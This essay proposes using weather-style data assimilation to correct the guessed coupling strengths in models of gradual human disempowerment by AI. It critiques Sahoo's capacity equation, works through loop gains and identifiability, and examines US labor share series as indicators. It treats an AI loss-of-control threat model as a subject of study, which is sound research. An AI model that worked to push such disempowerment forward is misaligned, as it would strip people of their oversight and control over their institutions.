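# Updating models of AI-driven societal change as new data arrive

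## Why coupling strengths are guesses and how data could correct them

Models of AI-driven societal change are sets of equations that describe how the spread of artificial intelligence might shift influence over the economy, politics and culture away from people. Their forecasts depend heavily on coupling strengths, the numbers that set how strongly change in one domain drives change in another. Nobody has measured these numbers, so modelers guess them. Meteorologists developed a family of statistical methods called data assimilation to revise a weather model's estimates each time an observation arrives. In principle, the same methods could adjust the guessed coupling strengths to better fit observed data.

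### Gradual disempowerment

Most of this modeling is based on the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) that humanity could lose control of its civilization without a coup by machines or a sudden jump in what AI can do. According to the paper, markets, governments and other large systems serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people in order to function, which keeps them roughly aligned with human interests even where nobody is steering.

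Firms need workers and pay them wages. Labor has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending, which wages largely fund, makes up around 70%, so firms mostly produce what households want. If AI does the work, money will stop going mainly to workers, and firms will produce for whoever has it. States need taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and a population that broadly complies. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, which is that an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken once AI systems could write, spread and select ideas without needing people to adopt them.

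The losses would also reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and swaying public opinion, win looser rules, and replace more workers. Links between systems can also keep each system in check, since states regulate markets and public opinion restrains states. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that these links carry harm as easily as help (the tobacco industry spent decades influencing both policy and attitudes), and that fixing a problem in one system can move it to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens can meet their basic needs, but they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues make a persuasive case that links can work against people, but they don't estimate how strong any link's effect is, net of the restraint it also provides.

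Later writers disagree about which link comes first. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the entry point, from which bad values spread to politics, then to economic regulation, then to faster AI adoption and back to culture. Kulveit and colleagues give the three systems no such order. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of this kind explain too little about the social domains they bring in. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework and suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. Much of this dispute is about the relative sizes of the coupling strengths, so data should be relevant to it.

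### State, coupling and loop gain

A model's state is the set of quantities that describe society at one time, such as how far influence over policy has shifted away from citizens. A parameter is a number in the equations that governs how the state changes. Coupling strengths are parameters, and so are damping rates, which determine how fast a shift fades if nothing reinforces it.

The gain of a feedback loop is the product of its couplings divided by the product of the damping rates. If the gain is above 1, a disturbance grows. In an invented example with two domains, a shift in the economy pushes politics by 0.3 of the shift's size each year, a shift in politics pushes the economy by 0.2 of its size, and each shift fades at a rate of 0.25 a year. The gain is (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.96, so any disturbance eventually dies away. If the 0.2 were 0.22, the gain would be 1.06 and the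 same disturbance would grow.

So a 10% error in one coupling can reverse the model's long-run answer. The two versions also behave almost alike at first. Once the domains are changing together, the disturbance shrinks by about 0.5% a year in the first version and grows by about 0.7% a year in the second, so ten years of imperfect indicators might well fail to show which version is right.

Irreversibility is separate from a high loop gain, though people often confuse the two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires both that people have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and that no realistic means of restoring it remains. A gain above 1 meets neither requirement by itself. A government can still stop a self-reinforcing drift by cutting one of the couplings, for example by keeping corporate money out of elections. The drift becomes irreversible when nobody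 is able to do this any longer.

### Sahoo's capacity equation

That capacity is the subject of one of the few attempts to put numbers into the argument. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines governments after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Officials chase visible crises, hand more and more decisions to AI systems because deliberation is slow, and lose the skill to question what the systems recommend. The equation is short:

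C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α × [capacity unused])

C is human decision-making capacity, the ability of institutions to contest and change AI recommendations. D is the share of allocation decisions that institutions make without human deliberation. The parameter δ (delta) is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α (alpha) is the loss from disuse. The bracket equals 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. A second equation creates a feedback loop by making delegation rise as capacity falls, but Sahoo specifies only the direction of that effect, not a formula.

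With δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, each year of complete delegation, with the capacity unused, removes 17% of the remaining capacity. Sahoo reports that with these values, capacity crosses a threshold of irreversibility after 15 to 20 years, below which rebuilding it costs more than any institution would rationally pay. Slower or faster parameter values change the date a great deal. The table's third and fourth columns come from a hand calculation with the same equation, which assumes that the threshold is a quarter of the starting capacity and that delegation is total from the first year.

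| Case | Published years to threshold | Year of crossing, disuse term off | Year of crossing, disuse term on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (δ 0.03, α 0.02) | 40–50 | 46 | 28 |
| Baseline (δ 0.08, α 0.09) | 15–20 | 17 | 8 |
| Fast (δ 0.15, α 0.15) | 8–12 | 9 | 4 |

The assumed threshold is a guess, because the paper gives no value for it. It reproduces all three published ranges as long as the disuse term never applies. If the term applies every year, the baseline date moves from year 17 to year 8. To know whether society has one decade or two, a reader therefore needs the threshold's value and the rule for when capacity counts as unused, as well as δ and α.

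The values of δ and α come from analogies. For δ, Sahoo cites firms that lost 5–15% of their operational knowledge per task cycle after outsourcing, a British prison service that lost about 8% of its internal capability a year after privatization, and experiments in which people who relied on AI grew 10–15% worse each month at correcting its mistakes. The sources for α concern fading cognitive skills and organizational forgetting. None of these sources covers a government delegating to AGI, since there has been no such case to study.

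The analogies also mix monthly and annual rates. A loss of 10% a month compounds to about 72% a year, and 15% a month to about 86%, yet Sahoo converts the monthly figures from the AI experiments into an annual δ of 0.10 to 0.15. Sahoo also treats α inconsistently, scaling monthly skill losses to an annual rate of 0.08–0.12 in one paragraph and equating them with 60–95% a year in another. One source for the monthly figures, by Lewandowsky and colleagues, is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which seems an odd basis for a decay rate. Sahoo concedes that the estimates contain substantial uncertainty and says that the ideal check would be a statistical fit to more than 30 years of data from many institutions. But the values 0.08 and 0.09 are placeholders, and so is the estimate of "15 to 20 years".

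In Sahoo's model, the factor that multiplies capacity each year can never exceed 1, so capacity can fall or stay the same but cannot grow. The equation has no term for hiring, training or reform. Sahoo is reassured that changing δ and α alters the timeline but not the endpoint. However, no non-negative values of these parameters could have produced a recovery, so trying three pairs does not test whether recovery is possible.

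Sahoo compares the theory with real data on US federal spending on prevention, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo finds the fall consistent with the theory, but it is probably consistent with several others too, and the paper never uses the figures to adjust δ or α.

### The forecast and update cycle

Data assimilation supplies the missing step of correcting a model's estimates as data arrive. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a cycle of forecasts and updates. The forecast carries the current estimate and its uncertainty forward to the date of the next observation. The update then uses that observation to correct both. The next forecast starts from the corrected estimate, and the cycle repeats for as long as data keep coming.

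Bayes' rule governs the update. Write x for the unknown quantity and y for the observation:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y)

The prior, p(x), is the probability that the model assigns to each value of x before the new figure arrives. The likelihood, p(y | x), is the probability of reading y if the true value were x. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The posterior, on the left, is the probability of each value of x given the new figure. Values that would have made the observation likely gain probability, and the rest lose it. The model then carries the posterior forward in time, and the result becomes the next prior, which is why *Data-Centric Engineering* (2021) calls data assimilation a form of recursive Bayesian estimation.

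If every uncertainty follows a bell curve, applying the rule takes only arithmetic. Suppose a model forecasts that labor's share of national income (which has several competing definitions) will be 54.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. The published figure is 52.8%, with an observation error of 0.5 points. The innovation, or the observation minus the forecast, is −1.2 points. The next step is to decide how far to move the estimate toward the observation.

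The Kalman gain is the fraction of the innovation that is added to the forecast. It equals the forecast's variance divided by the sum of the forecast's and the observation's variances, here 1.0² / (1.0² + 0.5²) = 0.8. The estimate therefore moves from 54.0 to 54.0 + 0.8 × (−1.2) = 53.04, or about 53.0. The new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 1.0² = 0.2, so the standard deviation falls to 0.45, below both the forecast's 1.0 and the indicator's 0.5. If the indicator's error had been 2.0, the gain would have been 0.2 and the estimate would have moved only to 53.8.

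Then the model runs forward again and the uncertainty widens, because the economy also changes in ways that the equations do not explain, which modelers call process noise. If process noise added a variance of 0.16 by the next release, the standard deviation would rise from 0.45 to 0.6, and the next gain would be about 0.59. Without process noise, the gain would shrink toward zero as readings of a steady quantity accumulated, and new data would eventually barely change the estimate.

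The new standard deviation deserves suspicion because its formula does not contain the observation. If the indicator had been 45.0, nine points below the forecast, the standard deviation would still have been 0.45. Carrassi and colleagues explain that the Kalman filter, which repeats this update over time, is the best possible estimator when the model is linear and the errors are unbiased, follow a bell curve and have a known size. If the error figures are too small, the filter's standard deviations will be too small, even when its estimates are badly wrong.

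The same update can also correct the estimate of a number that no statistical office publishes, such as the strength of the coupling from AI adoption to wages. Modelers can run the model many times with a different coupling strength in each run. Runs with a strong coupling forecast a lower labor share. If the measured labor share is below the average forecast, those runs fit better, so the update raises the estimate of the coupling as it lowers the estimate of the labor share. The size of the change depends on how strongly the coupling and the forecast labor share are correlated across the runs. Data can't correct the estimate of a coupling that has no effect on anything measured.

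### From the atmosphere to society

Meteorologists adopted these methods because a weather model needs a description of today's atmosphere to compute tomorrow's. *A McKean optimal transportation perspective on Feynman-Kac formulae* (2013) traces what may be the first use of the idea to 1922, when Lewis Fry Richardson had to interpolate scattered readings onto a grid. Rudolf Kalman published his filter in 1960 for problems in control engineering, and it later helped guide the moon flights. According to its own history, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, founded in 1975, began with a scheme that weighted forecast and observations by their relative errors, and in 1997 switched to one that fits all the observations in a time window at once, using the forecast model as a constraint.

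According to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues in *From space to forecast*, the center takes in around 800 million observations a day, of which about 60 million are available for use after quality control. Weather models still have far more variables than observations, roughly a billion against ten million by Carrassi and colleagues' count. The model has to fill the gaps, and it can because the laws of physics limit what the air over an unobserved stretch of ocean can do.

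Societal models have little data, and the equations that would have to fill the gaps are in dispute. An indicator released quarterly yields only 40 readings in a decade. *Challenges in Complex Systems Science* (2012) noted that social models lack the established laws behind weather and climate models, and left open whether the assimilation procedures could be used more generally. By 2024 there was some progress. In *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, a survey of simulations built from many interacting households and firms, Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024) list Kalman and particle filters applied to inequality and financial markets. They also judge the literature "not yet mature enough for general guidelines", and say that economists who give up the assumption that people optimize have no agreed general framework to replace it.

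Nobody appears to have published a study that assimilates indicators from the AI era into a coupled model of disempowerment, and the closest existing work is modest. *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (2023) applied a particle filter, which weights many model runs by how well they fit the data, to the spread of lockdown policies among 164 countries, and described such uses as "extremely rare". Sendera (2019), in *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model*, took a small model of elites, commoners, wealth and nature that can end in collapse, and fitted it to data sampled from a run of the model itself. This is a reasonable way to compare fitting methods, but it doesn't test whether the model resembles any society.

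People also react to dangers and to forecasts of them. In a model of the New York metropolitan area that Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe, epidemic and economic outcomes were about the same whether officials imposed a lockdown or residents cut their contacts and spending out of fear of infection. Forecasts of societal change, unlike hurricane forecasts, can change the outcome they predict. A legislature may respond to a forecast of vanishing human influence by passing a law that makes the indicators come in better than the model predicted. Unless the model includes that reaction, the update will treat the gap like any other forecast error and lower the coupling strength, even though it may have been right.

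## Writing a societal model in a form that data can correct

A filter can correct only the quantities that a modeler has written into the equations. The usual way to write them is as a state-space model, which has one equation for how the state evolves and another for how observations arise from it. In the notation of Carrassi and colleagues, lightly simplified:

x(t) = M(x(t−1), λ) + η(t)

y(t) = H(x(t)) + ε(t)

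In the first line, x is the state, λ (lambda) stands for the parameters, M carries the state forward one step, and η (eta) is process noise. In the second line, y is the set of observations, H is the observation operator, which converts a state into expected indicator values, and ε (epsilon) is observation error.

### State variables and time step

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the share of popular content created by people, and the complexity of legislation, which roughly indicates whether humans can still follow the law. It's safer to treat influence as a hidden state and these measures as imperfect readings of it than to use the measures themselves as the state. Laws can grow more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and a model built directly on that indicator would count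 every such change as lost influence.

The smallest model that covers all three domains has three hidden indices: e for the economy, p for politics and c for culture. Each measures how much influence people have lost in that domain. At 0 they have as much as in the starting year, and at 1 they have none.

The time step should suit the data. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (2020) describes an animal whose position is recorded every 8 hours, which makes it hard to detect behavior lasting less than 16 to 24 hours. Similarly, a model with a yearly step and yearly data will miss an effect that comes and goes within a quarter. A yearly step is still reasonable, since few political or cultural indicators come out more often. Every rate in the model must then be annual, so damping of about 2.6% a quarter would be entered as 10% a year.

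### The transition equation

Each year the indices change as follows:

e(t+1) = 0.9 e(t) + k1 c(t) + u

p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + k2 e(t)

c(t+1) = 0.9 c(t) + k3 p(t)

The economy drives politics, politics drives culture, and culture drives the economy. The term u is AI's outside effect, such as the replacement of workers that would happen regardless of politics and culture. Without input, each index loses a tenth of its value a year, so the damping rate is 0.1 and the loop gain is k1 k2 k3 / 0.001.

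Suppose that all three couplings equal k, all three indices equal x, and u is zero. Two lines give the threshold:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + k x(t) = (0.9 + k) x(t)

0.9 + k > 1 when k > 0.10, and at k = 0.10 the loop gain is 0.10³ / 0.001 = 1

If the couplings differ, the long-run growth factor is 0.9 plus the cube root of k1 k2 k3, so one strong link can make up for a weak one. With every coupling at 0.08, the gain is 0.51 and a disturbance eventually shrinks by 2% a year. With every coupling at 0.12, the gain is 1.73 and the disturbance eventually grows by 2% a year. Under a steady push of u = 0.01, the economic index levels off at about 0.20 when the couplings are 0.08 but keeps climbing when they are 0.12.

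Other models of AI and society have thresholds of the same kind. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) proves that disturbances in its linear model die out if the spectral radius, the size of the largest growth factor in the system, is below 1. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), where people and an AI system update on each other's beliefs, a spectral radius above 1 can lock in a false belief. With 101 agents, the spectral radius exceeds 1 if the people and the AI give each other's reports a weight above 0.1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), acceleration is self-sustaining when three feedback channels add up to more than 1. Including the economic channels requires estimating five more elasticities, so unmeasured couplings are a problem in that model too.

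The choice of arrows is an assumption. In *Memetic Capture*, the ring runs the other way. Sahoo describes influence running both ways between every pair of domains, which makes six arrows. For instance, economic power buys political campaigns and media, and regulation determines which industries stay profitable. If all six arrows had the same strength k, the growth factor would be 0.9 + 2k and the threshold would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. A modeler who left out three real arrows could therefore call a society stable when it wasn't.

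Writing out the equations also exposes gaps that a diagram can hide. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) describes a loop from human cognitive capacity to data quality to model capability and back to human capacity. But its equation for human capacity includes how much thinking people hand over to AI, not model capability. The loop's last link is therefore missing unless better models lead people to hand over more thinking.

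### The observation operator and the two kinds of noise

Weather satellites record radiation, but weather models contain temperature and humidity. To compare the two, *Learning Data-driven Surrogate and Correction Models for Satellite Observations* (2026) uses a physics program called RTTOV as the observation operator. RTTOV computes the radiation that a satellite should record above the modeled atmosphere, and a trained correction then reduces the remaining mismatch with the actual observations.

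Culture has no comparable physics, so the modeler has to propose a rule. Suppose the indicator y is the share of popular content made mainly by AI, and the rule is y = 0.05 + 0.5c + ε, where c is the cultural influence people have lost. With these invented numbers, 5% of content would be AI-made even if people had lost no influence, and each further 0.1 of lost influence would add 5 percentage points. If the model forecasts c = 0.10, it predicts an indicator of 10%. An observed value of 12% then gives an innovation of 2 percentage points.

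Carrassi and colleagues list three sources of observation error, and all of them apply here. The first is instrument error, such as mistakes by software that detects AI-made text. The second is error in the rule, which may be wrong because a person can use AI to write exactly what they wanted to say. The third is the error of representativeness, which arises when the data and the model describe different scales, for example when the content comes from two large platforms and c describes a whole society.

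Process noise here would include court rulings and waves of strikes. Modelers rarely know the size of either process noise or measurement error, and *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* (2018) treats both as unknowns to estimate. The two are hard to tell apart in a single series. Barraquand and Gibaud (2025) report in *Identifiability of linear stochastic state-space models with application to ecology* that earlier studies of animal populations found that overestimating one could hide an underestimate of the other. A second, independent measurement of the same quantity helps because both readings reflect the real change but have separate measurement errors. The ecological guide rates such repeats well above a longer series and cites a suggestion that some managers should count a population twice every second year instead of once a year.

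The two noises should also be independent. Barraquand and Gibaud show that even in a model with one state variable and one indicator, the parameters can no longer be separated if the noises may be correlated by an unknown amount. Bad weather, for example, can both kill animals and make the survivors harder to count. Similarly, a government that is losing capacity might cut its statistical office's budget.

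### Keeping the indices between 0 and 1

A Kalman update can push an index below 0 or above 1. If the estimate of c is 0.03 and a low reading produces a correction of −0.05, the new estimate is −0.02, which is meaningless. The usual remedy is to update the logit of the index, z = ln(c / (1 − c)), which can take any value, and then convert back. A correction of −1 on the logit scale lowers an index of 0.50 to 0.27, but only lowers an index of 0.03 to 0.011. On this scale the index can never be exactly 0 or 1, so it has to start at a small positive value rather than 0.

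*A comparison of nonlinear extensions to the ensemble Kalman filter* (2021) distinguishes transformations that only enforce bounds from those also designed to produce a bell curve. A plain logit guarantees only the bounds. *Gaussian Anamorphosis for Ensemble Kalman Filter Analysis* (2023) points out that transforming the state can also make a linear observation operator nonlinear. For example, the straight-line rule for AI-made content becomes an S-shaped curve in z. If an indicator measures the index directly, Carrassi and colleagues advise transforming both in the same way, which keeps the operator simple.

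The logit doesn't stop the transition equations from carrying a growing index past 1. One fix is to multiply the coupling and outside-push terms by the share of influence not yet lost, so that the first equation becomes e(t+1) = 0.9 e(t) + (1 − e(t)) × (k1 c(t) + u), and likewise for the others. Near zero, this version behaves like the original and has the same threshold. But with every coupling at 0.12 and no outside push, the indices level off at 1 − 0.10/0.12, or about 0.17, so a society with runaway losses in the linear model loses only about a sixth of human influence in this one. A different way of limiting growth would give a different end point, and early data could hardly show which was right, so the linear model is best read as a description of how the process starts.

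### Where the priors come from

Each coupling needs a prior, which is a probability distribution set before the first observation. Carrassi and colleagues list historical records, theory and expert opinion as possible sources, and warn that the choice of prior can strongly affect the results, sometimes for the worse. Historical analogues, which Sahoo used for the decay rates, are the easiest source to use. For instance, data from states that depend on oil revenue might help estimate k2, the effect of lost economic influence on politics. Analogues can mislead, so the prior should be wider than the spread among them.

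Structured elicitation is slower. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their answers, and revise them privately before the organizers combine the revised estimates. To reduce overconfidence, each expert gives a best guess for each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. A single risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used the procedure with nine cybersecurity experts, and its ransomware model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each.

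The three-index model has only three couplings, but a panel needs a concrete question to estimate each one. For k2, it could be asked, "If people lost another tenth of their economic influence this year, how much political influence would they lose next year as a result?" An answer of 0.008 means k2 = 0.08. Suppose the panel is 90% confident that the true value of k2 lies between 0.04 and 0.16, and gives the same estimate and range for the other two couplings. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the three errors are independent, these answers imply a probability of about 18% that the loop gain is above 1. With best guesses of 0.10 instead of 0.08, the probability would be 50%. If the panel's errors on all three couplings rose and fell together, the 18% would become about 30%. Such correlation is a real concern when the same people answer every question, as the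 risk-modeling methodology recommends.

A logarithmic scale also rules out negative couplings. But economic losses might provoke voters into reclaiming political influence, which would make k2 negative and cause the loop to dampen changes instead of amplifying them. If a prior gives negative values zero probability, no amount of data can raise that probability, so the prior for every coupling should put some probability below zero.

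Experts also differ in skill. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, examines Cooke's Classical Model, which weights each expert using two scores. The calibration score measures how well the expert's stated uncertainty matches reality, and the information score measures how narrow their ranges are. Nobody knows the true value of any coupling, so the scoring questions would have to be about something checkable, such as next year's value of an indicator.

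Language models can replace the expert panel. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses them in every role, including the mediator's, which makes it easy to repeat an elicitation with one input changed. In the risk-modeling methodology, simulated experts agreed closely with one of two human groups, and their estimates from two similar benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These results are evidence of consistency on cybersecurity questions, but they provide little evidence of accuracy on k2. Several personas played by one model also probably share its mistakes.

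### Checking whether the indicators can separate the couplings

Some parameters remain unknown however much data arrives. In the ecological guide's simplest example, y = αβx, doubling α and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so data can determine only the product αβ. Barraquand and Gibaud work through a real case, a model of lapwings in which observers count only adults. The birth rate and the chick survival rate appear only as a product, so the data can determine four quantities, including that product, but not all five of the model's parameters.

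The three-index model has the same problem because political influence has no natural unit. Suppose an indicator reads y = h × p plus error, where h is an unknown scale factor. A society with k2 = 0.08, k3 = 0.08 and h = 0.5 produces exactly the same data as one with k2 = 0.16, k3 = 0.04 and h = 0.25, if p and its process noise are twice as large in the second society. The data can therefore determine the product of k2 and h, but not their separate values.

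The loop gain is the same in both descriptions because k2 × k3 is 0.0064 in each. So whether the loop feeds itself doesn't depend on the units, even though the individual couplings do. To give the couplings a meaning, the modeler has to fix h, for example by defining what a political index of 0.5 would look like. The experts need that definition before anyone asks them about k2. The co-evolution model has a similar redundancy, because four of its parameters enter the equations for data quality and model capability only through two products.

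Hidden domains can also prevent data from determining a model's parameters. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always imply different data. Barraquand and Gibaud find that a model of two interacting species is identifiable when observers count both species, but not when they count only one. In the three-index model, a perfect record of e alone, with u known and no noise, would reveal nothing about the couplings except the product k1 k2 k3.

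A short record can be too little data to estimate even an identifiable model. Barraquand and Gibaud attribute most of the estimation failures in ecology to series that are too short or vary too little. A modeler can check for this before any data arrive by simulating the model with known couplings, adding realistic errors, and trying to recover the couplings from the simulated data. The table gives a rough version of this test. It compares a society whose couplings are all 0.08 with one whose couplings are all 0.12, starting all three indices at zero and applying a push of 0.01 a year. The last column pools the differences over ten annual readings and divides by an assumed error of 0.01 per reading.

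| Index | Year 10, couplings 0.08 | Year 10, couplings 0.12 | Separation in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy (e) | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| Politics (p) | 0.021 | 0.032 | 1.8 |
| Culture (c) | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.8 |

Even with no process noise and u known exactly, all three indicators together separate the two societies by 2.0 standard errors, so a decade of good data would only just distinguish a society that settles down from one that runs away. The economic index is nearly useless for telling them apart, because the push has to pass through politics and culture before it returns to the economy. Raising k1 alone from 0.08 to 0.12 changes e in year 10 by about 0.0003, a thirtieth of the assumed error, so ten years of data would leave the panel's beliefs about k1 almost unchanged.

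Fitting software may not reveal any of this, since it usually returns a single best estimate even when many values fit equally well. The ecological guide recommends plotting how the fit changes as each parameter varies, where a flat line is a clear sign that the data can't determine the parameter. It also recommends comparing each parameter's posterior with its prior. If the two largely overlap, the data have added little information about that parameter. There are also exact algebraic checks, but Barraquand and Gibaud's program could not complete them for four or more interacting species, which is a practical reason to keep the number of domains small.

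### Equations or agents

An agent-based model would replace the three indices with simulated households, firms and officials. Sahoo chose equations because they allow exact analysis of where the system ends up, but with averages, readers may not see who lost influence. In the New York pandemic model that Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe, high-income people lost fewer jobs but cut their spending more, a pattern that a single economic index cannot represent.

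Agent-based models are much harder to correct with data. Tang and Malleson (2022), in *Data assimilation with agent-based models using Markov Chain sampling*, imagine tracking ten phones that could each move to any of eight areas. Even if every phone's starting area is known, the chance that one run matches all ten new positions is about one in a billion, so a filter that keeps only matching runs would fail at the first step. Kalman filters avoid this problem by assuming that uncertainty follows a bell curve, which suits either/or choices badly. If a crowd in a hall can leave by two exits, the average forecast places people between them, where nobody will be. Tang and Malleson instead search for whole histories that fit the observations, but their published method is practical only for agents that each carry a few bytes of information.

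Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona conjecture that Kalman and particle filters work best when only aggregate data are available. When some data on individual agents exist, they favor rewriting the model as a probabilistic graphical model, which specifies which variables depend directly on which others. This makes it feasible to calculate how likely the data are under the model. Researchers have used the approach for opinion dynamics and housing markets.

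Most of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose are aggregates, so a small equation model with a filter suits them better than an agent-based model. Agent-based models could still help where detailed records exist. For instance, a labor market simulation built on payroll data could estimate how quickly AI adoption shifts income away from workers, and that estimate could serve as a prior for u.

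## The labor share as an observation

The labor share is the fraction of income from production that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. It is the most obvious indicator for e, the index of lost economic influence, because it should fall if AI takes over the work that people are now paid to do, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The US government has also published it every quarter for decades, and few political or cultural indicators have a record like that.

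With invented numbers, the observation operator could be

y = 54 − 50e + error

where y is the labor share in percent. If the share falls by one percentage point, e rises by 0.02, and an error of half a point in the share becomes an error of 0.01 in e. Under a steady push from AI of u = 0.01, the share would fall by half a point in the first year.

### Competing series

The best-known US series comes from *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The BLS adds employees' compensation to an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, then divides the total by the output of nonfarm business. That sector produces about 76% of GDP and excludes government, nonprofits, farms and owner-occupied housing. The labor share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *A new low for American workers*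 (Crosby, 2026) reported a second-quarter figure of 52.8%, revised from a first estimate of 52.9%.

Another common measure divides employees' compensation by gross domestic income (GDI), the total income earned from production in the country, which in theory equals GDP. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6% for the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first reported that quarter's income in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on November 25. Modelers have to look up the share in the bureau's interactive tables, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) decided to stop attaching tables to its GDP releases from April.

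In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York, economists at the Tax Foundation think tank, prefer a net measure. They first subtract taxes and depreciation, which is the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software.

| Measure | Counted as labor income | Divided by | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS labor share | Employees' compensation plus estimated pay of the self-employed | Nonfarm business output | 52.7% (Q3 2026) |
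| Compensation share | Employees' compensation | Gross domestic income | 49.6% (Q3 2026) |
| Wage share | Wages and salaries only | Gross domestic income | 41.5% (Q2 2026) |
| Net share | Employees' compensation | Private income after taxes and depreciation | 68.3% (Q2 2026) |

All four figures are valid, but a modeler who switched series halfway through a record would add a jump to the data, and the filter's estimates would show a large social change that never happened. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60% doesn't match any of the four, so it would be a poor starting value for a model that uses one of these series.

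### Why a fall is not by itself evidence about AI

The labor share was falling long before the current AI boom. It was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to Crosby, and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020, according to S&P Global (2026). In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), economist Gregory Daco attributes the productivity gains behind the recent fall mostly to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. DiSalvo and York find that capital's share of net income made its largest jump in 2020 and 2021, before the release of today's AI tools.

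The labor share can also fall in a single quarter for reasons that have little to do with technology. It is hourly pay divided by the product of prices and output per hour, so its growth rate is roughly pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by the economist Jared Bernstein (writing as econjared), recommends keeping this equation in mind. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of August 2026, second-quarter pay grew at an annual rate of 2.7%, the price of the sector's output at 7.0%, and productivity at 1.4%. The share therefore fell at an annual rate of about 5.7%, or 1.4% in the quarter. Without productivity growth, it would still have fallen by 1.1% that quarter, because prices rose faster than pay. AI may have held pay down, but we can't tell from these numbers.

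Policy can also move the labor share. As DiSalvo and York point out, every dollar of tariff revenue counts as nonlabor income. In Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, former BLS commissioner William Beach said that deportations might explain a record low, since total pay grows more slowly when the workforce does. The historian Joseph McCartin replied that absent workers produce no profit either. McCartin's argument is stronger, because losing workers reduces both the numerator and the denominator of the share. In the three-index model, u would absorb all of these influences unless the modeler gave them separate terms.

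### Disputes about the definition

A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop. BLS assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector, and treats the rest of their income as capital income. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, 2013) attributed about a third of the decline to this method. DiSalvo and York estimate that the share of self-employment income that BLS assigns to capital has grown from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half today.

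By a rough calculation, moving another 30% of self-employment income from labor to capital takes 2.0 points off labor's share of GDI, since self-employment income is 6.7% of GDI. The effect on the BLS series is larger, about 2.6 points, because that series covers only nonfarm business, which is 76% of the economy. The series averaged 61.7% in the 1990s, according to S&P Global, and has since fallen 9 points. If the true split of self-employment income hasn't changed, the method explains 29% of that fall, which is close to the estimate by Elsby and colleagues for the earlier period.

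Some economists avoid the problem by studying only corporations, where wages and profits appear on separate lines. But tax changes have encouraged the owners of many professional firms to take their pay as business profit. Bernstein cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the decline in the corporate labor share since 2000 to this relabeling. The two estimates of a third can't be added because they concern different series.

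The way national accounts treat intellectual property raises a larger doubt about the decline in the labor share. Suppose a firm with revenue of $100 million pays $60 million in wages, buys $5 million of software and has no other costs. If the accounts treat the software as a running cost, the firm's value added is $95 million and its labor share is 63.2%. If they treat it as an investment, value added is $100 million and the share is 60.0%, although nobody's pay has changed. The US accounts began treating software as an investment in 1999, and research and artistic works in 2013. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, 2020) attributes the entire decline to this change. Heavy spending on AI software would therefore lower the measured share even if no worker lost any income.

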